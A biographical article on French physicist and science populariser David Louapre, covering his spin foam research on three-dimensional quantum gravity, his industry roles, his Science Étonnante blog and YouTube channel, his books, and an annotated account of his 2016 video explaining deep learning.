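# David Louapre: from theoretical physics to Science Étonnante and AI

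## Doctoral research in quantum gravity and a career in industry

David Louapre (born 1978) is a French physicist who left academic research after his doctorate and has worked in industry ever since. French-speaking audiences know him mainly through Science Étonnante ("astonishing science"), the blog and YouTube channel that he built up alongside his jobs. Those jobs have taken him a long way from where he started:

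- **2002–2004:** papers on quantum gravity with the physicist Laurent Freidel, written at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Lyon
- **Until 2018:** about fifteen years of research in the materials industry, including the direction of a research centre at Saint-Gobain, the French maker of glass and building materials
- **From 2018:** scientific director at Ubisoft, one of the largest video game companies
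- **By February 2026:** Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops openly available AI models

### Where he took his doctorate

Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Canada, counts Louapre among its alumni and introduces its interview with him by saying that he completed his PhD there. In an older, otherwise identical copy of the interview, the institute said that he completed a Master's degree there instead. In both versions Louapre talks about leaving academia "after my PhD", so he claims a doctorate, but it is unclear which institution awarded it.

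Louapre's papers suggest that he did his doctoral research in Lyon. *Diffeomorphisms and spin foam models*, which presented his first results with Freidel in 2002, lists Freidel at both Perimeter and ENS Lyon, but Louapre only at ENS Lyon. In it, Louapre acknowledged a grant from the French research ministry and money from the Eurodoc programme of Rhône-Alpes, the region around Lyon. *Ponzano-Regge model revisited I* gave the same addresses two years later. Albin Michel's press sheet for his book *Le labo du jeu vidéo* calls him a former student of ENS Lyon and a doctor in quantum gravity, but doesn't name the institution that awarded the doctorate.

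Louapre's Canadian connection probably came through Freidel, who, according to Perimeter Institute, had been a long-term visitor there since 2002 and mentored several graduate students. A Lyon doctorate with some time in Waterloo would fit the evidence, and would make Louapre an alumnus in a looser sense than the web page implies. This is an inference from addresses and grants, and only the thesis record (title, year, institution, supervisor) could settle it.

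### Why the sum over geometries is infinite

General relativity describes gravity as the shape of space-time. In quantum theory, physicists calculate probabilities by adding up contributions from every way something could happen. Combining the two suggests adding up contributions from every possible shape of space-time, which is extremely hard in the four dimensions we live in.

Freidel and Louapre worked in three dimensions. Gravity in three dimensions has no gravitons (the particles that would carry gravitational waves), and empty space without a cosmological constant is flat everywhere, so the theory is much simpler. It still raises many of the difficult conceptual questions, such as what "time" means when geometry itself is uncertain, which makes it a useful place to practise. The two papers cover only the Euclidean case, in which all three dimensions behave like space.

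A spin foam model makes the sum definite by cutting space-time into cells and summing over their possible quantum geometries. Giorgio Ponzano and Tullio Regge proposed the first such model in 1968. Their recipe goes like this. Cut the three-dimensional space into tetrahedra. Give every edge $e$ a "spin" $j_e$, which can be 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on, and read it as a length of $j_e + 1/2$ in suitable units. For each tetrahedron, compute a number called the 6j symbol from the spins of its six edges. Physicists already used 6j symbols for combining angular momenta, and for large spins they turn out to reproduce a discrete version of Einstein's theory. Then multiply everything together and sum over all the spins:

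$$Z = \sum_{\{j_e\}} \; \prod_{\text{edges}} (2j_e+1) \prod_{\text{tetrahedra}} \{6j\}$$

The answer is infinite. To make it finite, Ponzano and Regge capped the spins, divided once per vertex by a factor that grows with the cap, and then let the cap go to infinity. They chose the factor because it made the result independent of how finely one cuts up the space. That is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't explain why the original answer is infinite. According to Freidel and Louapre, later papers on the model gave the same justification.

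Their own explanation is that the sum counts the same geometry over and over.

For example, if you put a new vertex inside a tetrahedron and connect it to the four corners, you get four smaller tetrahedra and four new edges, and the model sums over the lengths of those edges. For the inside to be flat, the four lengths must satisfy one condition, which leaves three free numbers, the coordinates of the new vertex. Moving the vertex changes the lengths but not the shape of the original tetrahedron, yet the model counts each position as a new geometry. The model also includes tetrahedra turned inside out, so the vertex can be any distance outside the original tetrahedron, and the sum repeats the same geometry infinitely many times.

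Physicists call this kind of redundancy, in which many descriptions correspond to one physical situation, a gauge symmetry. Here it is what remains of a central symmetry of general relativity, the freedom to move the points of space around smoothly (by a "diffeomorphism") without changing the physics. It survives the cutting into tetrahedra, which one might have expected to destroy it. Rocek and Williams, whom the paper credits, had found the same sliding freedom in 1984 in Regge's non-quantum way of cutting up space-time. Freidel and Louapre proved that it also survives in the quantum model and accounts for the infinite factor.

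The proof starts from the energy-like quantity (the "action") that controls the sum. After the cutting, it takes the form

$$S = \sum_e \mathrm{tr}(X_e Z_e),$$

where $X_e$ is the vector along edge $e$ and $Z_e$ measures the curvature around that edge. Now shift one vertex by a vector $\Phi$. Every edge that ends there changes by $\Phi$, so the action changes by $\mathrm{tr}(\Phi \sum Z_e)$, with the sum running over the edges at that vertex. But curvature obeys a rule, the Bianchi identity, by which the $Z_e$ around a vertex add up to zero, and so the action does not change at all. (This is the simplified story. Rotations in three dimensions give different results in different orders, so the true identity has correction terms, and much of the paper's algebra goes into adjusting the shift to match them.)

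The amount of repetition is the volume filled by three-dimensional vectors shorter than a cap $k$. This volume is proportional to $k^3$, and equals $k^3/3$ in the paper's conventions. Ponzano and Regge's factor grows in exactly the same way. They divided by it to make the result independent of the cutting, and the same division is needed to count each geometry once. Freidel and Louapre can therefore derive independence from the cutting instead of having to require it.

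A positive cosmological constant, which gives the universe a built-in tendency to expand, provides a check on this reading. In the Euclidean case it curls space up into a sphere, so a vertex can move only within a finite volume and the infinity should disappear. It does in a known variant of the model, due to Turaev and Viro, which has a highest allowed spin and a finite sum. The variant's factor per vertex also grows in the same way as the volume of the sphere.

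### Removing the repetition with a tree

Dividing infinity by infinity is legitimate if you do it with a cap, but it is unpleasant. The alternative is gauge fixing, which means picking one of the many descriptions and counting only that one.

Freidel and Louapre do this with a tree, a set of edges that touches every vertex without closing into a loop. In a space with $V$ vertices, the tree has $V-1$ edges. They set the spin to zero on each edge of the tree and sum over the spins of the other edges as before. An edge of spin zero collapses, so its two ends merge, each triangle that contained it folds flat, and that triangle's other two sides become one.

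In the divided tetrahedron, the boundary keeps the corners from sliding, so it is enough to collapse one edge, between the new vertex and a corner. The three small tetrahedra that contain this edge flatten, and the fourth stretches to fill the original tetrahedron, which undoes the subdivision.

The same thing looks even simpler in another form of the model, where one sums over rotations instead of lengths. Walk once around an edge and you come back rotated by some amount $G_e$, and flatness means that this amount is nil. The model imposes that with one delta function per edge, a function that is zero everywhere except at the required value, where it is infinite:

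$$Z = \int \prod dg \; \prod_e \delta(G_e)$$

Around the new vertex, though, the four rotations always combine to give no rotation, so if three of them are zero, the fourth must be zero too. Its delta function then enforces nothing and contributes only its infinite value, which is the sum of $(2j+1)^2$ over all spins, or $1 + 4 + 9 + \dots$. Capped at $k$, this sum is again roughly $k^3/3$. The tree removes exactly these redundant conditions.

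Gauge fixing usually introduces a correction factor, the Faddeev–Popov determinant, which could easily have made the method useless in practice, but here it equals one. The argument works inwards from the outside of the tree. An outermost vertex has only one edge in the tree, and flatness around all its other edges forces flatness around that one too, so its correction is trivial. Removing those edges makes the next layer outermost, and the same argument applies again.

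The results so far are solid mathematics about a toy model. The last part of the paper is more contentious because it draws a conclusion about four dimensions. Alejandro Perez and Carlo Rovelli had proposed a four-dimensional spin foam model in which the sum is finite. If the infinity comes from a symmetry that the theory should have, a finite sum may be a problem rather than an advantage. Freidel and Louapre suspected that the finite model breaks this symmetry and gives different weights to descriptions of the same geometry.

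A defender of the finite model could reply that its gauge may already be fixed. Freidel and Louapre thought this unlikely, since a gauge-fixing factor generally links distant parts of the space, whereas the finite model multiplies purely local factors. They presented their case as a plausibility argument and conceded that a symmetry missing from the small pieces might reappear at large enough scales, and that there was not yet a very good reason to prefer either view. In four dimensions the spins sit on triangles and represent areas, so the picture of a sliding vertex does not carry over directly.

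### Particles, and the infinities that stay

In the 2004 paper, Freidel and Louapre completed the programme for three dimensions and corrected a few things, including the exact form of the action from 2002. In 2002 they had fixed only the sliding symmetry. They had left the other symmetry, the freedom to choose a different set of axes inside each tetrahedron, because it contributes only a finite factor in the Euclidean case. With real time the factor would not be finite, so they now fixed both symmetries at once, using two trees. One runs along the edges, as before, and the other runs through a dual network, which has a point in every tetrahedron and a line through every triangle.

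They had also believed in 2002 that one overall shift of the whole structure still needed fixing. That shift has no effect, so they had counted one symmetry too many.

A counting argument shows why two trees are about right. The simplest closed space has 5 vertices, 10 edges, 10 triangles and 5 tetrahedra. Each tree takes up 4 lines, which leaves 6 rotations to integrate over and 6 delta functions to fix them. The two numbers also match for every other closed three-dimensional space. The paper warns that this counting is naive, because two of the conditions imposed by the delta functions might still overlap and make the result infinite.

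The bigger novelty is the inclusion of matter. In three dimensions, a particle turns the space around it into a cone instead of pulling on things at a distance. It is as if one cut a wedge out of a sheet of paper and glued the edges together. The angle of the missing wedge is $8\pi G m$ for a mass $m$, where $G$ is the strength of gravity. The wedge can't be larger than the full circle, so no particle can be heavier than $1/4G$. At the tip of the cone the gauge symmetry fails, and the quantities that were redundant elsewhere become the position and orientation of the particle. Adding a particle without spin to the Ponzano–Regge sum requires surprisingly little change. One lets its path run along edges of the tetrahedra and replaces the factor $2j+1$ on those edges with another known function of $j$ and the mass.

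In the paper, Freidel and Louapre work through the example of a sphere with $n$ particles on it over a stretch of time, which forms a kind of cylinder. They cut this into $6n$ tetrahedra with every vertex on the boundary, so that no vertex is free to slide and only the axes need fixing. The integrals can then be evaluated one after another. The result is finite and agrees with the more traditional method of quantising the theory as a system that evolves in time. If two of the particles swap places on the way, one of them comes out with its momentum rotated by an amount that depends on the other, which does not happen to ordinary particles without gravity.

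If the two ends of the cylinder are glued together, the answer becomes infinite again, even with gauge fixing. This is because the formula then counts the possible quantum states of the system, and there are infinitely many. The paper acknowledges this and adds that the sum stays infinite for any closed space containing a torus (the surface of a ring) that cannot be shrunk away inside that space. For certain other closed spaces, the paper says a finite answer is expected, "but we haven't checked".

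The method removes the infinity that comes from counting one geometry many times, but not one that comes from there being infinitely many things to count. In 2004 the two authors had only partly worked out for which spaces the method is enough.

### Saint-Gobain and Ubisoft

Louapre did not stay in academia after his doctorate. In the interview with Perimeter Institute, he recalls considering two alternatives, teaching and research in industry, but doesn't say what put him off a university career. He chose industry, and says he has "always felt a bit guilty" about not passing on what his own teachers had given him. He says the YouTube channel let him make up for this, and he thinks it has had more impact than he would have had as a teacher.

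Louapre began his industrial career in materials, a field unrelated to spin foams. He worked in it for about fifteen years and eventually ran a research centre for Saint-Gobain.

In 2018 Ubisoft hired him as scientific director. *Raphaël Granier de Cassagnac*, a profile of a particle physicist in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research organisation, gives the best outside view of his work there. Granier de Cassagnac was developing a video game about particle physics, with the working title REVEAL, in which players move through fantastical landscapes and can see cosmic rays and other normally invisible things. The European Research Council had rejected his funding application, and the money he had found from French research bodies in 2017 was running out. Then he met Olivier Dauba, a vice-president at Ubisoft, and the newly hired Louapre. He recalls that both liked the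 idea immediately and that he sensed "a very strong appetite for science".

That encouraged him to ask for something larger, a chair in video games at the École polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris where he works. The two sides signed in early 2019. Ubisoft paid for the chair as a patron, which left the researchers free to work on any science and with other game companies. The chair employed four games professionals (a developer, a designer, an artist and a project manager) and planned courses in which students would build a scientific game of their own. One early project, with the school's linguists, aimed to create dialogue that adapts to changes in the game's world, such as the weather.

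According to the man who made the proposal, Louapre was one of two people at Ubisoft whose interest moved it forward. But the game and the chair are Granier de Cassagnac's, and the dialogue project belongs to the chair.

Louapre described the job more broadly, telling Perimeter Institute that he was helping to bring science and artificial intelligence, particularly large language models, into the mechanics of games, the rules that determine what players can do and what happens when they do it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that learns its numerical settings from examples. It is trained to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Louapre names no game or feature, so the interview is evidence of what he worked on, but not of what reached players.

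Louapre says he cares about games because players have to act and decide instead of just watching, as they can with a video. He regards this as a great way to learn problem solving and the scientific method. Because of that, and because so many people like playing, he came to think that games could have an even bigger impact than videos.

Perimeter's record for Louapre (2025), an *Alumni Stories* video dated 24 September, still lists him at Ubisoft. Within five months he was at Hugging Face, where Albin Michel gives his title as "AI Scientist / Educator". The "Educator" part fits his own account of his career. Asked what had brought him to where he was, Louapre said that many of his professional opportunities had, surprisingly, come from the YouTube channel, and he did not credit quantum gravity or materials.

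## The blog, the YouTube channel and the books

Louapre started the blog in 2010, while he was still in materials research, and added the YouTube channel a few years later. In Cécile Michaut's *Vulgarisation scientifique, mode d'emploi* (2023), a handbook for scientists who want to explain their work to the public, he says that both were hobbies. Her portrait of him is the fullest account of how he works. Like the Perimeter interview, it rests largely on what he says about himself, so it is better evidence of his aims than of what his viewers learn.

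### From posts to videos

Almost anything could become a post. In its first winter, Science Étonnante covered the prisoner's dilemma, the hardness of silicon carbide, the direction in which snail shells coil and the orange faces people have in road tunnels. In the summer of 2011, Science Étonnante readers got the Syracuse conjecture, which Louapre introduced as a marvellous problem that an eight-year-old can understand. Take any whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Then do the same to the result, and keep going. Starting from 7, you get

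$$7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.$$

The conjecture is that you always reach 1, whatever number you start from. Nobody had proved it when Louapre wrote about it.

Michaut dates the channel to 2014, while CNRS Le Journal's *La médiation scientifique à l'honneur* gives 2015. Louapre's announcement on Science Étonnante supports the later date, since he presents the launch as new for the start of 2015, though he may have opened the account earlier. The first videos were as varied as the blog posts, covering Stephen Hawking, the four-colour theorem (any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ), free will, secret codes and the genetics of lactose intolerance. Several reused subjects from old posts. At first he made roughly one video a week, and he soon told his readers that his time and energy now went into videos. By 2023 he was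 making one a month.

Louapre told Michaut that video combines the advantages of writing and speaking, and he told Perimeter Institute that it had seemed a wonderful way to interest the general public, and young people in particular, in science. He also admits that it is much less interactive than people had promised. Blanchard (2025), in *La médiatisation des vulgarisateurs scientifiques sur YouTube*, uses interactivity to distinguish popularisation, which sends knowledge one way to as many people as possible, from "mediation", which allows an exchange. By that definition Louapre is a populariser, and he sees his videos as a complement to meeting people in person.

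Louapre says that keeping the channel as a hobby is both lucky and a strength. He doesn't need it to pay the rent, so he feels no pressure over what to cover and is guided by what he enjoys. People who try to live from such videos have less freedom. Lecture Jeunesse, a French association concerned with young people's reading, interviewed 14 science YouTubers and found that YouTube itself paid them very little, so anyone who wants to make it a job has to find most of the money elsewhere. Louapre still had something to lose if the channel got a bad reputation, because it also helped his career.

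He has used the freedom to make his videos more demanding. When many other channels appeared, he left most subjects to them and concentrated on physics and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He says that he reaches people who already like science and that he allows himself to be "more and more technical". When Michaut remarks that this could be called elitist, Louapre answers that other channels aim at very different levels, and that he is glad they do.

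### How he writes an explanation

Louapre begins by reading the scientific literature, including for subjects far from his training. He then writes an extremely detailed plan, followed by a script in which he writes out every sentence. The writing is the slow part, as he goes back over the plan, the sentences and even the commas, and removes jargon wherever he can.

While writing, he tries to picture what the reader is thinking each time he introduces a concept or a diagram. He tries to include every step because of the "curse of knowledge". Once you understand something, it is hard to remember what it was like not to, and you leave out steps that now seem obvious. Some of his corrections are tiny, such as replacing *alors* ("then") with *donc* ("therefore") to make clear that one thing follows from the other, or bringing in a curve half a second later.

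He applies the same principle to the pictures. He likes the blackboard, where a teacher builds up the reasoning bit by bit, and dislikes slides that show everything at once. Viewers shown a finished graph have to work out where to look first. He tries to reproduce the blackboard's gradual build-up with animation, adding the axes, the curve and the labels one at a time, each with the sentence that explains it.

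Michaut calls the results little gems of teaching and says that everyone recognises their quality. She gives no test of what viewers understood, and portraits in how-to books tend to be favourable. The Académie de Grenoble's *Science étonnante* (2021) is a more independent source. In this short notice, the regional education authority recommends the blog to philosophy teachers as accessible and uncompromising on rigour.

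In 2011 Louapre wrote on Science Étonnante that physicists looked unlikely to find the Higgs boson, which they had sought for decades. CERN announced its discovery in July 2012, and the next day he added a dated note to the top of the post saying that the boson had apparently been found.

### Rigour, accessibility and the Bogdanoff twins

The notice from Grenoble praises the blog for being both accessible and rigorous. Louapre thinks nobody can be perfectly both. He describes a frontier that limits how rigorous an explanation can be at a given level of accessibility. You can choose either level first and then raise the other as far as the frontier allows, and he holds that no position on the frontier is better than another.

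Economists use the same picture for any two goods that compete with each other. Some explanations are still worse than others, because a text is below the frontier if an error in it could be corrected without making it any harder to follow, and such errors should be fixed. But the picture rules out the common complaint that a film for beginners is worse than a lecture for students because it leaves out the equations, since the two sit at different points and serve different people. One could still object that some points matter more than others, for instance because far more people need the beginner's version. Louapre's claim is about the quality of the work, and he doesn't say how many popularisers should work at each point.

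He went further in a blog post of 3 January 2022, quoted by Michaut, and defended even bad popularisation. He wrote it after the twin brothers Igor and Grichka Bogdanoff died within a week of each other. They had presented science and science-fiction programmes on French television since the late 1970s, and many physicists disliked the twins. In *The Bogdanoff Affair*, the physicist John Baez (2010) recounts how a rumour spread in October 2002 that the twins had published at least five meaningless papers in physics journals as a hoax, and had earned doctorates from the University of Burgundy with this work. The twins insisted that the work was serious, but this did little to improve their reputation.

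Louapre owed them something, because they were partly responsible for his wanting to become a physicist. Because of his own history, he still thought that even bad popularisation could do more good than harm in fields like fundamental physics, though he wrote that he knew it was good form to be indignant about the misleading images of people who simplify too much.

The frontier can't support this argument, since bad popularisation presumably lies below it. Louapre needs a separate claim, that such programmes attract more people than they mislead, or at least that the attraction matters more. He offers himself as an example. It is a real one, but physicists who owe their vocation to the twins know it and can say so, while most people who came away with a false idea of the big bang don't realise it. Restricting the claim to fundamental physics helps him, because few people will ever act on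 a wrong belief about the early universe, whereas the same leniency would be much harder to defend in medicine.

The case against the twins also goes beyond oversimplification. In *La mystification Bogdanov*, an investigation for the astronomy magazine *Ciel & Espace*, Fossé (2004) called their bestseller *Avant le big bang* misleading. He objects to some of the physics, including a passage that reads as if the expansion of the universe changed distances inside the solar system, which it does not, because gravity holds the solar system together. His more serious charges are that the twins doctored quotations and claimed scientific endorsements they did not have. Fossé wrote 17 years before Louapre's post, so he was not answering it, but these charges fall outside what Louapre defended. Although a crude image may lead a curious teenager to look for a better book, false endorsements make it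 harder to tell which books are better.

### Audience and recognition

All the available figures come from Louapre or from people promoting or honouring him, but they are consistent. In 2023, Michaut put total views at over 100 million, while CNRS Le Journal reported more than 110 million views and 1.3 million subscribers. In the undated Perimeter interview, given while he was at Ubisoft, Louapre says he has almost 1.5 million subscribers and that some videos have more than 2 million views. Albin Michel reported 1.5 million subscribers in spring 2026.

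That is a lot for science in French. Few French science channels have more than a million subscribers, according to Blanchard. *Les chaînes YouTube culturelles et scientifiques francophones* (Hutin, 2018), an inventory of more than 350 channels supported by the culture ministry, named Louapre among the most followed of those who were not professional popularisers. Albin Michel calls his channel the main one for popular science in French, which looks generous judging by views. Lecture Jeunesse credits the five biggest French-language science channels with 900 million views, an average of 180 million each, although its count may come from a different year.

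Louapre is especially proud that "only" about 70% of his audience is in France, because many people watch from Canada, Belgium and above all Africa.

He also told Perimeter that many students write to say that the channel attracted them to science, though he told Michaut that he reaches people who already like it. With an audience this size, both can be true, and neither views nor letters show how common each case is. He thinks younger children fall out of love with science between primary school and the first years of secondary school, when an amusing subject turns into a difficult one that schools use to select pupils. He says YouTube is not the way to reach them, and has tried to do it through their teachers instead, by working for the channel of La main à la pâte, an association that promotes science in schools.

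In September 2023 Louapre received the scientific mediation medal of the CNRS, which goes to scientists and research support staff for outreach that promotes science in society, in a single project or over many years. In its announcement, the CNRS (2023) listed him with the physicist Wiebke Drenckhan, who uses art to explain science, the mathematics association MATh.en.JEANS, a book on the climate and an online museum of the history of justice. The medal was in its third year, and France Universités (2026), the association of French university heads, counted 19 medals awarded between 2021 and April 2026. It is therefore less exclusive than a major research prize, but it is unusual for someone working at a video game company to receive it. The CNRS evidently uses "mediation" more broadly than Blanchard does, since it honoured Louapre for videos that he considers mostly one-way.

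He is also a knight of the National Order of Merit, and has received the Paul Doistau–Émile Blutet prize for scientific information from the Académie des sciences and the Jean Perrin prize of the French Physical Society.

### The books

*Mais qui a attrapé le bison de Higgs ?* ("But who caught the Higgs bison?") takes its title from a confusion between "boson" and "bison". In the book, Louapre answers about twenty questions from his daughter, including how many stars are in the sky, how big an atom is and what the Higgs boson is. It won the Paris-Saclay area's science book prize in 2017, and Flammarion reissued it as a 266-page pocket edition in May 2022, according to the book's page at Les libraires, a Canadian bookshop.

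In *Insoluble mais vrai !* ("Unsolvable but true!"), Louapre turned to questions that nobody can answer yet. According to the blurb of the 2023 paperback, these include why we sleep, how life appeared and what dark energy is. Flammarion published the book in 2017 with drawings by Lison Bernet, and the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense catalogue lists it at 187 pages.

Dark energy is an example of such a puzzle. Gravity pulls matter together, so one would expect the expansion of the universe to slow down. In 1998 astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that it is speeding up. "Dark energy" is a name for whatever causes this. The simplest candidate is the cosmological constant, which also appeared in Louapre's work on spin foams and can be thought of as the energy of empty space. If every distance in the universe doubles, the density of matter falls by a factor of eight ($2^3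 = 8$), but the energy in each cubic metre of empty space stays the same. So the expansion slows at first because the effect of matter is stronger, then speeds up once matter is spread thinly enough for the effect of the constant to be stronger.

This fits the observations well, but the constant's size is hard to explain. Quantum theory also gives energy to empty space, and a straightforward estimate is roughly $10^{120}$ times too large. In 2015 Louapre had made a video about the biggest prediction error in the history of physics, as physicists usually call this mismatch.

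Albin Michel published his later book, *Le labo du jeu vidéo*, on 22 April 2026. It is a large illustrated book that draws on the field he worked in at Ubisoft. It explains the science and algorithms behind video games, including how to generate a convincing mountain range, how light behaves on water, and how to make a body move and a face show feeling. It also covers sound, crowds, hardware and the sociology of players. The publisher calls it a masterpiece and the first book on the subject for the general public.

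## Machine learning as a subject of the channel

Louapre was explaining artificial intelligence to the public years before he had a job that involved it. In the summer of 2014 he wrote a post on Science Étonnante about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a human. The test had been in the news a few weeks earlier, presumably because the organisers of a London contest had announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed it. Early in 2015, just after launching the channel, he opened another post with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

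A chess program can play fairly well by brute force. It goes through its own moves, the possible replies, its answers to those and so on, then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side give some 1.5 million sequences. In Go, a player has about 250 choices per turn, and the same calculation gives nearly 4 billion. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, so it could ignore most of those sequences. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo* on 27 January.

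Louapre also made a video on Go. At the start of his episode on deep learning, he says viewers may already have heard of the technique in that video, so it probably discussed AlphaGo.

The deep learning episode, number 27 according to Pearltrees' *Le deep learning*, shows in detail how Louapre explains the subject. Its description links to a lecture that Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of the field, gave at the Collège de France on 4 February 2016. Louapre ends the episode by inviting viewers to an event in Lyon on 16 April, so it came out between those dates. He still worked in materials at the time, and on the episode's page on the French teaching site Pixees, *What is called deep-learning*, he describes himself as an R&D manager by day and a science populariser by night.

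### Two knobs and a straight line

In the English transcript, Pixees' *What is peep learning* (2022) (the typo is in the title), Louapre starts with a botanist who measures the diameter and height of many trees of one species. On a graph the points lie roughly along a straight line,

$$y = ax + b,$$

where $x$ is the diameter and $y$ the height. He describes $a$ and $b$ as two knobs that an algorithm turns until the line fits the points. That is the learning phase. Afterwards the knobs stay where they are, and the line gives an estimated height for any new tree whose diameter you know. He adds that "prediction" may be a poor word for this, because it means guessing a missing value and not foretelling the future.

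He doesn't explain how the algorithm knows which way to turn the knobs. The usual method is to measure the error and reduce it. Suppose that the current line has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, with diameters in centimetres and heights in metres. For a tree 20 cm across, it predicts 11 m. If the tree is really 12 m tall, the error is 1 m, and its square is 1. Raise $a$ to 0.51 and the prediction becomes 11.2 m, which brings the squared error down to 0.64. The same change may make the line worse for other trees, so the algorithm adds up the squared errors of all of them:

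$$E = \sum_i (a x_i + b - y_i)^2$$

It then turns each knob slightly in whichever direction lowers the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

A straight line has two knobs, far too few for recognising a picture or a fraudulent card payment, so Louapre introduces neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights and the threshold are its knobs. Connecting the outputs of some neurons to the inputs of others makes a network, which you use in the same way as the straight line but with many more knobs.

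The all-or-nothing neuron is easy to picture but hard to train. If the total is 3 and the threshold is 5, a slightly larger weight doesn't change the output, so the error can't be used to tell whether to raise or lower that weight. Practical networks use neurons whose output rises gradually once the total passes the threshold. Backpropagation can then work backwards from the error at the end of the network, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This gives the direction in which to adjust every weight at once, which matters when there are millions of them.

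Louapre says that such a network is a mathematical construct inspired by the brain, not a model of it. He puts the brain at around 100 billion neurons, each with up to several thousand connections. The English transcript gives the total as "about a million to a billion connections", which is almost certainly a mistranslation of "a million billion". He thought an artificial network on that scale was obviously impossible. Some published language models now have more than a trillion weights, far more than any network had in 2016 but still hundreds of times fewer than his figure for the brain.

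### From pixels to wheels

Even a small photograph of 400 by 400 pixels gives a neural network 160,000 numbers to process. Louapre explains that before deep learning, people wrote a separate program to reduce the picture to a few features. To tell cars from buses and bicycles, for instance, the program might count the wheels and windows and compare the width with the height. A small network then used those numbers to classify the picture. The results depended heavily on the choice of features, so most of the intelligence came from the person who chose them.

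In deep learning, researchers skip the summary and give the raw picture to a network with many layers. Louapre says only that "particular structures" make this possible. In image recognition the main one is the filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the results. On an evenly bright patch of sky, the positive and negative terms cancel, and the result is 0. On a patch with brightness 0 on the left and 10 on the right, the result is 30, so the filter detects vertical edges. It needs nine weights, whereas a neuron that took in the whole photograph would need 160,000. Filters in the next layer take the first layer's results as input and can respond to combinations of edges,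 such as corners. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

The last layer gives a probability for each category. If a photograph's label is "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability $p$, the usual error is $-\ln p$, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.1 for 90%. Training then works as it did for the trees, but with far more parameters to adjust.

A network could also get a low error by memorising its examples, so researchers test it on pictures it was not trained on. In an example from Université de Bordeaux's *Introduction au Deep Learning*, a network trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits misread 33 of 10,000 new ones.

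### Why 2012?

Photographs of everyday things are much harder to recognise than digits. Louapre traces progress on them through an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that a Stanford laboratory released in 2009. By his count, it had grown to more than 15 million images in over 10,000 categories. The contest used 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses per photograph. The winners' error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, according to Olga Russakovsky and colleagues' 2015 history of the contest, which is among the papers Louapre lists for the episode. A deep network cut the rate to 16% in 2012. The best rate was below 7% in 2014 and just over 2% in 2017, the contest's last year.

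LeCun had used such networks since the 1990s, but for two decades few others believed in them. Louapre attributes their sudden success partly to better algorithms and to graphics processors that made the calculations fast enough, but he says the "real reason" was the data. This seems too simple, because competitors in 2010 and 2011 also had ImageNet, and older methods won. The data was necessary, since a deep network has so many adjustable parameters that it needs a huge number of examples, but the network and the fast processors set the 2012 winner apart.

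Louapre calls a trained network a "black box" because the function its knob settings produce is hard to interpret. He also says that a deep network can discover the concept of a wheel "without any help", and that wheels matter for telling vehicles apart. Another of his listed papers, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014), is relevant to both claims. They traced the activity of individual filters in a trained network back to the pixels that caused it. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures, and higher ones to dogs' faces or whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs. The probability of the right answer dropped sharply when the square covered the object, so the network was not just relying on the background.

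The network is therefore not a complete black box, and its features do come from training. But "without any help" is an overstatement, because people had labelled all the photographs. A filter that responds to wheels is also far from a concept of a wheel. Later researchers found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they now tend to look for features spread across many neurons.

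### Captions and invented pictures

Deep networks could describe a photograph in a sentence as well as name what was in it. Louapre mentions such programs, which could be useful to partially sighted people. In a 2015 paper that he lists, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues joined two networks to do this. One turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and the other used them to produce a caption word by word. On a measure of how many words a caption shares with captions written by people, their system scored 59 on one set of photographs, against 25 for the best earlier method and about 69 for humans. Such systems did one job each, whereas general-purpose models now describe pictures, answer questions about them and do much else.

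Inventing pictures was the application that interested Louapre most. He describes it, "to simplify", as running a network in reverse, so that numbers go in and a picture comes out. His examples include bedrooms, manga characters and album covers, which are his favourite.

The bedroom pictures come from a 2015 paper by Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala. Their method, a generative adversarial network (GAN), uses two networks, but Louapre's summary leaves out the second. The first, called the generator, turns 100 random numbers into a picture, and the second learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real, and adjusts the second network to detect them. In one test, the researchers took the numbers behind pictures of smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral faces, added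 those for men with neutral faces, and got pictures of smiling men. So the numbers do correspond to features, as Louapre says.

Louapre's other example, Google's Deep Dream, is closer to running a recogniser backwards. The network's weights stay fixed while the algorithm changes the picture, strengthening whatever shapes the network already responds to. He compares it to finding shapes in the clouds.

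### What he said AI could do

Louapre was enthusiastic but measured in 2016. He called image recognition "quite impressive" but said that artificial networks were far from the human brain and sometimes failed. He illustrated the difficulty of self-driving cars with an example from Fei-Fei Li, one of the people behind ImageNet, in which a car has to tell a crumpled paper bag, which it can drive over, from a rock, which it can't. His only prediction, that "this kind of algorithm will be everywhere" within a few years, proved correct.

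The episode doesn't discuss risk or regulation, but that doesn't show what Louapre thought about either. AI-generated pictures were still mostly a curiosity then. Some years later, a generated photograph of an attack on the Pentagon briefly caused a dip in the stock market, Scientific American reported.

### Later videos

Louapre dropped most other subjects because other channels had arrived, but that doesn't explain why he kept AI. His posts from 2014 and 2015 and the deep learning episode suggest he was already interested in it. He still spent far more time on physics. Of the 17 posts on Science Étonnante from his January 2022 piece on the Bogdanoffs to a video on image generators, about half concern physics or astronomy, and only the last is plainly about AI.

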